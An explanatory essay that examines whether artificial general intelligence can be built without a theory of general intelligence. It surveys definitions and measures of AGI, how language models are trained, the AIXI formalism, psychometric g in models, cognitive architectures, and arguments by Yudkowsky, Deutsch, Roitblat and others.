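# Can artificial general intelligence be built without a theory of general intelligence?

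## The question and the background it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine able to learn and do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Several companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are trying to build one, mainly by training large computer models on human writing and then training them further by trial and error. They have no agreed theory of general intelligence, which would explain what it is and how it works well enough for an engineer to derive a design. Some critics argue that the project must therefore fail, because people can build only what they already understand.

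Researchers have hoped to describe intelligence first and build it afterwards since the field began. The term "artificial intelligence" is usually traced to the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which rested on the conjecture that researchers could describe learning, and every other feature of intelligence, precisely enough for a machine to simulate it (Bergmann and Downie, 2024, *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*). Read literally, the conjecture is that a precise description is sufficient for building the machine. The critics' argument (the understanding argument, for short) is that such a description is necessary, which is a different claim and needs a separate defence.

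In practice, AI developers have not started from a theory of general intelligence. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from "a much simpler and less interpretable process", the training of a predictor on a very large body of data. His company has invested heavily in this method, so his view of how far it will go deserves some caution. But in describing how the company makes its models, he concedes the critics' factual premise that nobody there worked out a theory of general intelligence before building them.

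Two questions tend to run together in this dispute, and they need separate answers.

1. Must a builder of AGI first have a theory of general intelligence?
2. Do systems trained to imitate human text acquire abilities that reach beyond that text?

The first concerns what builders have to know, while the second concerns one kind of machine and is something experiments can directly inform. Opinions on the second differ sharply. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the philosopher Jacob Browning have written that "a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence", a line that Bergmann and Downie quote. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models were already general because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

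An answer to the second question can do much to settle the first. The developers of these systems have plenty of theory about statistics, optimisation and computer hardware, but none of it specifies what general intelligence consists of. If their systems nevertheless solve problems in many fields that the training text did not cover, then generality has arisen without a theory of it, and one clear counterexample is enough to refute the claim that such a theory is necessary. But if imitating text failed to produce generality, that would rule out only one method, and another that needs no theory might still work.

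A system might also go well beyond its training text and still fall well short of the human range. A defender of the understanding argument can then reply that the missing part is the one that needs a theory. Whether that reply is reasonable depends on what is missing, and so on what one means by AGI.

### A working definition

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has given a definition close to the one in the opening sentence: a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar one, requiring the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult but leaving out motor skills. It divides cognition into ten components, based on human intelligence tests, and scores OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) at 27% and GPT-5 (2025) at 57%. OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform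 people at most economically valuable work.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects definitions of AGI that use humans as the standard, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way. That may be right, but the understanding argument is about machines with the human range of abilities, however specialized that range is, so the human standard is the relevant one.

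The word "learn" in the definition matters because, once a company releases a model, the numbers inside it ordinarily stay fixed until the company trains it again. The model can apply a rule that a user explains during a conversation, but the conversation does not change those numbers. GPT-5 scored zero on the component that Hendrycks and colleagues call long-term memory storage. According to *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026), Hassabis counts continual learning and memory among the things still missing, and he now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029.

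Others think AGI is already here. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test. There is no generally accepted test.

### How a current model is made

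A large language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Software splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The function takes a sequence of tokens and returns the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

Take the sentence "Ice left in the sun melts." Given the first five words, a reasonably trained model might assign a probability of 0.5 to "melts", 0.1 to "will" and almost nothing to "sings". The sentence in fact goes on with "melts", so the prediction was fairly good. To train the model one needs a number for how good, and Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, sets out the standard one. The surprisal of a token is −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came. With p = 0.5 the surprisal is 1 bit. A model that spread its probability evenly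 over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, as an untrained one roughly does, would score about 16.6 bits on the same word. The loss is the average surprisal over all T tokens of a text:

loss = (1/T) × Σ −log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

A lower loss means better prediction. Perplexity, a common term in this literature, is 2 raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 1 bit gives a perplexity of 2, the same uncertainty as a choice between two equally likely tokens. A token's surprisal is also the least number of bits that a computer with access to the model needs to store that token, which is why Pachocki and others describe such a model as a compressor of text.

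Training starts from random parameters. After each batch of text, an algorithm called backpropagation calculates whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss. The training program then shifts each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure is called gradient descent. The first stage of training, called pretraining, repeats it over an enormous body of human writing and produces a base model.

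Parameters that favour "melts" in a sentence about the sun and "freezes" in a sentence about a January pond give a lower loss than parameters that treat the two sentences alike, so the procedure drifts towards the former without anyone entering the fact that ice melts. Agüera y Arcas makes the general point in Musser (2026), *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that predicting the next word is nominally a narrow task, but doing it well takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. The formula for the loss contains nothing about intelligence and would be the same if the text were a list of telephone numbers.

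Pretraining is imitation, since the right answer at every step is the token the human author wrote. To produce new text, software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. A base model continues a document, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further, still by imitation, on examples of helpful answers.

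The next stage, reinforcement learning, uses tasks whose answers a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with one correct number or software that has to pass a set of tests. The model produces many attempts at each task, usually with written-out intermediate steps. The program checks the results, and gradient descent makes the tokens of successful attempts more probable and those of failed attempts less so. Because the target doesn't come from human text, training can strengthen a route to the correct answer that no person ever wrote down. But the model's first attempts depend on the probabilities that pretraining produced, and if every attempt at a task fails, there is no successful attempt to strengthen.

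### Training distribution, generalisation and contamination

Whether a system reaches beyond its training text depends on what the text covered. The training distribution is the range of cases the training examples came from and how often each kind occurred. For example, if someone learns to drive in a flat town during a dry summer, her training distribution includes many roundabouts and parked vans, few steep hills, and no ice.

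Generalisation is correct performance on cases outside the training examples, and it comes in weaker and stronger forms. A learner driver who manages a new street in the same town has generalised only to another case of a familiar kind, but if she keeps control on her first icy hill, she has generalised beyond her training in a respect we can specify. For a language model, that difference may be a new combination of familiar parts, a rule absent from the training text, an unfamiliar field or a discovery. Developers commonly measure loss on held-out text, which they keep out of training. A low loss shows that the model has done more than memorise its examples, but not that it generalises in the stronger sense, because held-out text usually comes from the same sort of source as the training text.

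Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data. If the learner's instructor knows the examiner's route and drills her on it, she will probably pass, but we will learn little about how she drives elsewhere. A model's training data can be contaminated without any intent to cheat. Test questions appear on public websites, people discuss the solutions, and the next large collection of web text includes both.

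Removing the exact questions does not solve the problem, because a developer can also collect thousands of similar exercises. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises the general argument from *On the Measure of Intelligence*, a 2019 paper by the AI researcher François Chollet. A benchmark score measures skill, and enough training data can produce skill without any general capacity to reason. This is hard to rule out for a model trained on much of the public internet, because a task that looks new to the person who set it may still closely resemble something in the training data. In Musser's article, Joscha Bach, another veteran of AGI research, criticises the amount of text such models are trained on, saying that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a person has.

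### What the systems of 2026 can be evidence for

The leading systems of 2026 are trained by reinforcement learning as well as imitation. They write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and many can run programs or search the web during a task. When such a system does something remarkable, its success alone does not show which of these ingredients was responsible.

OpenAI's own figures give some idea of how much the later ingredients contribute. In November 2026 the company published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. He infers that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from what happens after pretraining and from the move to models that reason in writing, with the larger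 GPT-4.5 as the exception. Mint's *Explained* (2026) reproduces a list of caveats in which Pachocki grants that written-out reasoning drastically increases a model's capabilities without reducing its perplexity.

Imitation is still an important ingredient. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a study from the evaluation organisation METR, reports that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, some seven times as fast. The size of that acceleration is open to doubt. OpenAI measured the loss on a small held-out sample from its own codebase, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz reports Ord's suspicion but does not share it. If the acceleration is real, both stages of training are now improving,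 which makes it even harder for outsiders to tell their effects apart.

This mixture makes little difference to whether a builder needs a theory. A program that confirms that 17 × 23 is 391 contains some arithmetic and no account of intelligence, so a system that became general through pretraining and reinforcement learning together would still have become general without a theory. A critic can fairly answer that people choose the tasks and write the checkers, which puts human understanding of mathematics or software into the process. But this is understanding of particular fields, whereas the understanding argument is that a builder needs a theory of intelligence itself.

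A new theorem from a 2026 system is weak evidence about what imitation alone can do, because the system was also trained with reinforcement learning, which may have supplied the decisive part. Base models give cleaner evidence, and so do small models for which researchers chose every training example, though such models are much less capable than the systems people are arguing about.

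## What a reference model of general intelligence would have to contain

A reference model of general intelligence is an account of it precise enough for a builder to work from and check the result against. Critics who say that the AI companies have no model of intelligence may mean that the companies lack a definition, a measure, a theory of the mechanism, or a working example to copy. Each of these helps a builder in a different way.

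Suppose someone who has only read about refrigerators wants to build one. She learns what she is aiming at from a definition (a box whose inside stays colder than the room). She can use a measure, such as degrees of cooling per watt, to compare two attempts and keep the better one. A theory of the mechanism explains how the cooling happens: a liquid absorbs heat as it evaporates inside the box, and a compressor helps turn the vapour back into liquid outside, where it releases the heat. She can work out from this which parts she needs. If her neighbour owns a refrigerator, she can take it apart and copy the pieces, perhaps without ever learning why they work.

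The understanding argument is about the theory of the mechanism. A company can have a clear definition of AGI and a good test for it and still not know what to build. But a company that tries variants automatically and keeps whatever scores better may make a lot of progress with only a test.

### Universal intelligence and AIXI

The most exact definition of intelligence available is a mathematical formula. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) condenses well-known informal definitions into one, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then formalizes it.

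In their setting an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, the agent answers with an action, and the cycle repeats. A game of chess can be an environment, and so can a game of guessing coin tosses. The agent's result in one environment is the total reward it can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its universal intelligence, Υ, is a weighted sum of these results over all the environments that a computer can simulate:

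Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment and V(π, μ) is the expected total reward. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

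There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this use of Occam's razor to motivate the definition, and the weights do have odd consequences. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores below a crude program that tallies which actions have earned rewards after which observations, because chess is a single, fairly complex environment. That ranking seems right for a measure of generality, but running a hospital is also a complex environment, so a system's success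 at it would add almost nothing to its score.

A small example shows a deeper difficulty. Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 5 bits, so their weights are 0.125 and 0.03125. Agent A earns 1 in the first and 0 in the second, and agent B earns 0.5 in the first and 1 in the second.

- A: 0.125 × 1 + 0.03125 × 0 = 0.125
- B: 0.125 × 0.5 + 0.03125 × 1 = 0.094

A comes out as the more intelligent. But the length of a program depends on the language one writes it in, so the formula needs a reference machine, an idealised computer on which the programs run. Another reference machine could swap the two complexities:

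- A: 0.03125 × 1 + 0.125 × 0 = 0.031
- B: 0.03125 × 0.5 + 0.125 × 1 = 0.141

Now B leads by more than four to one, though neither agent has changed.

The choice of machine matters little for Kolmogorov complexity by itself. A translator program of fixed length lets one machine run another's programs, so the two complexities can differ only by about the length of a translator. But complexity is an exponent in the formula, so a difference of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the ranking of agents can depend on the reference machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple.

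The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had described earlier. At each step, AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in and weights each one by its simplicity and by how well it fits the history so far. It considers all possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K in general. Hutter also defined a computable version that considers only programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps, with a computing time per cycle on the order of t × 2^l. If l is 1,000 bits, enough for about 125 characters of text, 2^l is roughly 10³⁰¹. AIXI therefore specifies what an ideal agent should do but gives almost no help with how a practical machine could do it.

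*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that even the specification depends on the reference machine. With a bad choice of machine, AIXI starts out assigning a very high probability to an environment where any departure from some fixed policy brings zero reward forever. It therefore sticks to the policy and never collects the evidence that would correct it. When predicting bits, such an AIXI can stay with a policy that is right a third of the time, which is worse than random guessing. Under some reference machine, even a policy of doing nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter consider the machines in their proofs unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory criterion for a natural one.

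A builder can still take some guidance from the theory. Legg and Hutter work through a series of simple agents and argue that an agent will generally score higher if it remembers more of its history or plans further ahead. These are sensible hints, though engineers could have thought of both without the formula.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

Legg and Hutter's score depends on the rewards an agent collects, however its builder prepared it. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) treats that preparation as essential. It defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given what it started with, what it has experienced and how hard the generalisation is. Skill is only the output of this process. Leaving out some weights and averages, the contribution of one task, for a given level of skill, is

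generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

where priors are the relevant knowledge already in the system at the start, and generalisation difficulty reflects how little the training situations reveal about the test.

Suppose two systems learn an unfamiliar card game and come to play it equally well, with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6 for both. If the first needed 0.5 units of priors and experience combined and the second needed 5, their values are 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 and 0.6/5 = 0.12. An ordinary test of playing strength would give them the same score.

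For a large language model, the quantities in the denominator are hard to determine, because one would have to know how much of its training text, which covers most of the public internet, bears on a given card game. The full definition also rests on Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can compute it exactly. In *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, Bennett (2025) objects that it depends on a reference machine, as Legg and Hutter's definition does. He argues that this happens because both definitions treat intelligence as a property of software alone, whereas success also depends on the hardware that interprets the software and the environment in which it acts.

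In practice, researchers use Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks, collections of puzzles that are easy for people and hard to solve from memory. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a test may end up measuring aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, questions the definition itself. It accepts efficient learning as a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it. A person who learns slowly but then reasons very well about what she has learned would be a hard case for the definition.

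The definition gives a builder a target, which is to make a system learn from less, and leaves open how to do it.

### The human yardstick

Psychologists have measured human intelligence for more than a century, and a reference model can borrow their categories. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of mental abilities puts a single general factor, *g*, at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning (reasoning about unfamiliar problems) in the middle, and narrow abilities at the bottom. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one standard version lists 16 broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones. To measure machines, Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory broad abilities, such as smell and touch, and made ten components out of the rest. Each component counts for 10% of their AGI score, to reward breadth.

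Their paper calls Cattell-Horn-Carroll the most empirically validated model of human intelligence, and it may be, but it models how test scores vary together across people. A statistician with the results of many school sports days might find that children who sprint well also tend to jump well, and call this pattern something like explosive strength. The pattern would be real, but it wouldn't show her how a muscle contracts. "Fluid reasoning" is likewise a name for a group of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The model gives a builder a list of abilities to check but doesn't explain how anything produces them.

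Combining the checks into one score also involves a choice. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an average lets strength in one ability make up for the absence of another. A system that scores 100 and 0 on two components has the same average as one that scores 50 and 50. With a geometric mean (the square root of the product, for two scores), the first gets 0 and the second gets 50. Fourati therefore calculates a range of means, from the ordinary average to ones that penalize imbalance heavily, and averages the results. GPT-4's score falls from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5's from 58% (in the figures he uses) to 24%.

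The objection is a good one, but the new numbers depend heavily on how zeros are handled. A single zero would reduce many of these means to zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with one-millionth. GPT-5 has one zero, for long-term memory storage, and its geometric mean comes out at 16%. If the replacement value were a million times smaller, the mean would be about 4%. We can conclude that GPT-5 was much more uneven than its average suggests without relying on the exact figure of 24%.

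### A general factor in the scores of language models

The psychologists' *g* comes from Charles Spearman's 1904 observation that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on the others. A single number per person typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in scores. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute looked for the same pattern in language models, treating 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 as the people and 14 benchmarks as the tests.

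The pattern also appears in AI models, and it is stronger than in people. Eight benchmarks had enough models in common to compare, and all 28 correlations between them were positive, averaging 0.82. For the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming, one factor accounted for 90% of the variation in scores.

Some of this comes from the passage of time. Later models are better than early ones at everything, which would produce correlations even if each ability improved for its own reasons. When Krakauer subtracted the trend over time, the share fell to 77%. He also compared models from the same period. The factor accounted for 92% of the variation among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven released in the following six months. He takes the decline as a sign that laboratories had begun to specialise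 their models. That is plausible, but I would not rely on it with only seven models in each group. A further fall to 64% rests on only four models and a slightly different set of benchmarks. The general factor itself comfortably passed his significance tests, but the "fall" in the title is a suggestion that needs more data.

Krakauer distinguishes *g* as a statistic from *g* as a cause. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed long ago that the statistic can exist without the cause. Suppose there are a hundred small, unrelated abilities, and a vocabulary test draws on numbers 1 to 60 while an arithmetic test draws on numbers 40 to 100. People's scores on the two tests will correlate because the tests share some abilities, even though no general capacity is involved. Language models' scores could also correlate because the models train on much of the same text and their makers aim at the same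 benchmarks. So the 90% is evidence that the measured abilities have risen and fallen together, but it does not reveal a common mechanism, and a builder could not learn from it which part to make.

### Theories of the mechanism

*Artificial General Intelligence*, Wang's online introduction (2007, last updated February 2026), divides an AGI project into a theory of intelligence in ordinary language, a model that puts the theory into symbols or mathematics, and an implementation on a computer. This makes it easier to see what each project lacks. Legg and Hutter have a theory and an exact model, but nobody can implement the model. Companies that make large language models have a working implementation but no theory of intelligence behind it. Wang's own system, NARS, has all three layers, starting from the theory that intelligence is adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, but it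 has not come near the human range of abilities.

Wang also points out that these projects are trying to reproduce different things. Some copy the structure of the brain, while others aim to reproduce human behaviour or solve particular hard problems. Others aim for a set of cognitive functions, such as memory and planning, or for a general principle of rationality, as AIXI does. He thinks the best way to achieve one of these aims is usually a poor way to achieve the others. If so, the demand for "a theory of general intelligence" is ambiguous unless one specifies which of these the theory should explain.

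The nearest thing to a shared theory of the mechanism comes from research on cognitive architectures, which are programs that simulate how the parts of a mind work together. In 2017 John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom, who had worked on three different architectures (Soar, ACT-R and Sigma), set out what they believed their field now agreed on, which is now called the Common Model of Cognition. It has a working memory for what the mind is currently dealing with, a long-term memory for facts, another for skills, and modules for perception and movement. In the model, the mind runs in cycles of about 50 milliseconds. In each cycle, the skill memory matches its rules against the contents of working memory and selects one action. Longer thoughts are sequences of these cycles.

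When someone adds 27 and 15, working memory holds the two numbers and the goal of adding them. A rule for starting with the units requests the sum of 7 and 5 from the fact memory, which returns 12. In a later cycle, another rule writes down the 2 and keeps the 1 to carry, and the process continues until the answer, 42, is complete. Because each step takes time, a model of this kind predicts how long people need and where they make mistakes. Researchers who use ACT-R test their models by comparing a model's results with those of people doing the same task.

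This is a theory of a mechanism, and an engineer can build from it. Its weakness is in the content. In ACT-R, as Wang describes it, researchers write a separate model for each task, and each model adds assumptions about that task to the general ones. In the example, somebody would normally have typed in the rule about carrying. The Common Model includes ways of learning new facts and rules, but nobody has shown that they are enough to acquire the human range of skills from experience, which is what a builder of AGI most needs.

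### Whether there is anything to have a theory of

LeCun, one of the critics of language models in the previous section, thinks the search for general intelligence is misconceived. He said in a December 2025 interview that there is no such thing. He thinks people are highly specialised and seem general to themselves only because the problems they cannot grasp do not occur to them. They are good at getting around the physical world and dealing with one another, but computers have shown that they are rather bad at chess.

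Hassabis replied publicly that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that no finite system can be best at everything, and that any real one will be somewhat specialised to the problems it learned from. But he argued that the brain's architecture can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that people invented chess and the rest of modern civilisation with brains that had evolved for hunting and gathering. LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary. He granted that a person with unlimited pens and paper could carry out any computation, but said they would do it extremely inefficiently for most problems.

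Hassabis's view of the word "general" is stronger than LeCun's. Hardly anyone in the field has used it to mean ability at all possible problems. Pei Wang and Ben Goertzel wrote in 2007 that they meant a system with the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience. But LeCun is still right about efficiency, because the ability to learn anything in unlimited time is of no use to a builder, as AIXI shows. It matters which problems a system can learn quickly, and that depends on how it is specialised.

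Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, use the concept of generality without that of intelligence. They define a model's generality as its expected performance on tasks drawn from some distribution, and say there is no need to assume a hidden trait that produces the performance. In their illustration, engineers have to build a robot that plays handball, badminton and polo. One of them works on performance in all three games and gets a versatile robot without needing a quantity called athletic intelligence.

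This would weaken the understanding argument, since a builder can hardly need a theory of a trait that does not exist. Defenders of the argument could still ask for a theory of how one machine comes to perform well at so many things. The proposal also has the same problem as Legg and Hutter's formula. Somebody must choose the distribution of tasks, and a different choice can reverse the ranking, as with agents A and B.

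### The one working example

Human beings are the only example of general intelligence that everyone accepts. A builder could in principle copy the brain without a theory of it, but nobody can do this yet. In 2024 researchers published a wiring map of the whole brain of an adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. A wiring map also leaves out much about how strong the connections are and how they change with experience. Biologists published the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, in 1986, but they still cannot predict all its behaviour from the map.

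It is also hard to decide what a partial copy should include. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, observes that the field has only one example of general intelligence, the human brain. The brain sleeps, forgets, develops among other people and runs on about 20 watts, and without other examples it is hard to tell which of these facts matter for intelligence and which merely come with being an animal.

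There are several competing definitions and measures of general intelligence. The exact measures are impossible to compute, and the usable ones depend on someone's choice of tasks. The human brain is a working example, but no one knows how to copy it. There is no agreed theory of how intelligence works that covers the human range of abilities and that an engineer could use to design a machine.

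## The argument that we can build only what we understand

The understanding argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To make something on purpose, one must understand it.
2. Nobody understands general intelligence.
3. So nobody can yet make general intelligence on purpose.

Evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything, but it does not directly contradict premise 1, because evolution has no purposes.

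The conclusion follows only if "understand" means the same thing in both premises. A builder can understand at least four things, and a medieval baker understood three of them. She knew her goal, which was a light loaf. She knew the process, which was to mix flour and water, add a piece of yesterday's dough, leave it somewhere warm and bake it. She also knew how to test whether it had worked, by watching the dough rise and tasting the bread. But she did not know the mechanism. Until the nineteenth century nobody knew that yeast is alive, or that it feeds on sugar in the dough and gives off the gas that makes the bread rise.

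| Object of understanding | Premise 1: must a builder understand it? | Premise 2: does everyone lack it for general intelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | Yes, at least roughly | No, although definitions differ |
| The mechanism | No, as the baker shows | Yes |
| The process that produces the thing | Yes, by the time she succeeds | Unknown |
| The test for success | Usually, if she works by trial and error | Partly |

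If understanding means knowing the mechanism, premise 2 is true, but the baker is a counterexample to premise 1. If it means knowing the goal, premise 1 is plausible, but premise 2 is false, because researchers know roughly what a machine with the human range of intellectual abilities could do.

If the understanding required is knowledge of the process, premise 1 is close to a truism, because whoever succeeds will have carried out some process that works. But it is an open question whether training large models on text, and then by trial and error, is such a process. A critic who says that nobody has the right process assumes that the current method will fail, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

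The argument is most plausible if understanding means having a test for success. Trial and error requires a way to tell better attempts from worse ones. Researchers have not agreed on a test of generality, but they can test many of the separate abilities that AGI would need.

### What its defenders claim

In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) criticised researchers who hope to build AI without finding out how intelligence works. The essay opens with a conversation in which a man tells Yudkowsky that intelligence is too difficult to understand, so people will have to build it some other way, perhaps by copying the brain. Yudkowsky answers that it is hard to build a flying machine if all you know about flight is that birds somehow do it, but that someone with a concept of lift can see how a thing could fly without being exactly like a bird. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky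 AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the whole essay with a reply by the economist Robin Hanson.

He then lists five plans that seem to make understanding unnecessary. One could run the best neural networks on a computer as powerful as a brain, wait for the internet to become complex enough to be intelligent, type in a huge number of common-sense facts, copy a brain part by part, or evolve an AI as nature evolved people.

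In 2008, Yudkowsky thought that AI could be built without understanding it. He said that copying and evolution would eventually work, though evolution might need a computer the size of the Moon. His main objection was that supporters of such plans had no good reason to promise success. He compared AI researchers whose promises had failed to a medieval alchemist who could not explain why a particular recipe should produce gold. He also thought that working without insight was tedious and harder than it needed to be, and that it was unwise because builders who don't know how their AI works cannot predict that it will do any good.

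MinibearRex, in *[SEQ RERUN] Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, reposted a wiki summary that makes a stronger claim than Yudkowsky's essay: anyone who wants to make actual progress must truly understand what she is trying to make. A reader replied that machine learning routinely produces algorithms that nobody understands and that outperform other methods. This is a good objection to the summary, but it only partly applies to the essay, because Yudkowsky had already conceded there that a method can work without anyone understanding the result.

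Hanson replied that some systems may be a mass of details, with no compact insight to find. If intelligence is like that, waiting for a theory could mean waiting forever. Yudkowsky answered that one should first ask whether compact insights exist, and only then how soon anyone is likely to find them.

Another reader asked how the essay differed from telling AI researchers to stop studying neurons until they understood consciousness. Yudkowsky said this would be a perfectly legitimate remark to someone trying to build an artificial consciousness. He evidently applies the principle to any property a builder is aiming at, not only intelligence.

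He expected some of the five plans to work eventually, but not the plan to run neural networks on a powerful computer, which is the one today's systems most closely resemble. He has since changed his emphasis. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares describe modern AI systems as grown rather than crafted, and warn that companies may well produce a superhuman one that nobody understands.

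The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, treats understanding as a strict prerequisite for building AGI. His essay "Creative blocks", published in shortened form by the Oxford Martin School (2012), first argues that AGI must be possible, because a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical object in as much detail as one likes, and a brain is a physical object. He then says that the field had made no progress in sixty years, and blames this on mistaken philosophy. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that people create knowledge by guessing at explanations and criticising their guesses. He concludes that researchers who think of an AGI as a machine for turning experiences and rewards into ideas understand neither what they are trying to build nor how it would work.

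But his argument that AGI is possible also suggests a way to build one without the philosophy. Engineers who could scan a brain in enough detail could simulate it and have an AGI, whether or not they agreed with Popper.

Deutsch also thinks it plausible that only a single idea is missing. He reasons that humans can create explanations and apes cannot, so the information for how to do it must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. The whole program could still be long, just as a ten-line update to a large piece of software is useless without the rest of the code.

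Seven years later, in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch argued that the makers of an AGI will have to give up setting a testable objective and training a program to meet it, because an AGI has no fixed criterion for a correct output. A chess program has a fixed goal, and its programmers improved it by limiting its search to moves likely to reach that goal. An AGI could learn chess too, but it could also decide to play for the most interesting position, or refuse to play.

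This describes chess programs well but pretraining rather badly. Predicting the next token is also a fixed objective, but doing it well takes broad knowledge. A fixed criterion in training also doesn't guarantee a fixed goal in the result, since natural selection favoured reproduction and produced people who choose not to have children. Deutsch considers whether an AGI could evolve in a virtual environment, and his main objection is that the experiment would cause vast suffering. He also accepts that people would probably recognize an AGI. In September 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked him whether a future model would convince him if it solved quantum gravity and could explain how it did so and why it chose the problem. Deutsch said he thought it would.

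Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, states that a theory of general intelligence is needed. His central concept is "anthropogenic debt", the part of the problem-solving that people still do for the machine. He lists 17 human contributions to a language model, including the training data, the number and types of layers, the training task, the measure of progress, the choice of problems and the prompt. The machine only adjusts its parameters by gradient descent. He compares the machine to a runner who drives almost all of a marathon course and walks across the finish line.

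Roitblat thinks general intelligence requires finding new ways to represent a problem, and that nobody has a general method for doing this. He illustrates the missing ability with an old puzzle. The task is to cover a chequered board of 64 squares with 31 dominoes after two opposite corners have been cut off, leaving 62 squares. A program could try one arrangement after another, but the colours of the squares show that the task is impossible. Every domino covers one red and one black square, while opposite corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain. The same argument works for larger boards, where trying every arrangement would take far too long.

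The list shows how much people do, but counting its entries is a poor way to compare their contribution with that of training. The number of layers is a single figure, while training sets billions of parameters that encode nearly everything the model can do. Developers also choose many of the items by trying several options and keeping the best, which takes no theory of intelligence. Parents and teachers contribute a great deal to a person's intelligence in the same way. They give her a language, choose her exercises and mark her answers, and we don't usually conclude that her intelligence belongs to them.

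Roitblat may be right that the systems of 2025 depended too much on human framing to be general. That would show what those systems lacked, but it wouldn't show that anyone needs a theory to supply it. He wants a theory mostly for scientific reasons, since it would help researchers design experiments that distinguish a general ability from a collection of special tricks.

Peter Voss, an entrepreneur whose company develops a rival approach, blames the lack of theory for the way the field works. In *All you need for Intelligence is... What?*, he goes through many additions to language models, from human feedback to written-out reasoning and access to outside documents. He sees each as a reaction to some limitation rather than the product of thinking about what intelligence requires. He says the field is "stumbling blindly around design space". A child, by comparison, learns language from a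 few million words with a brain that uses about 20 watts.

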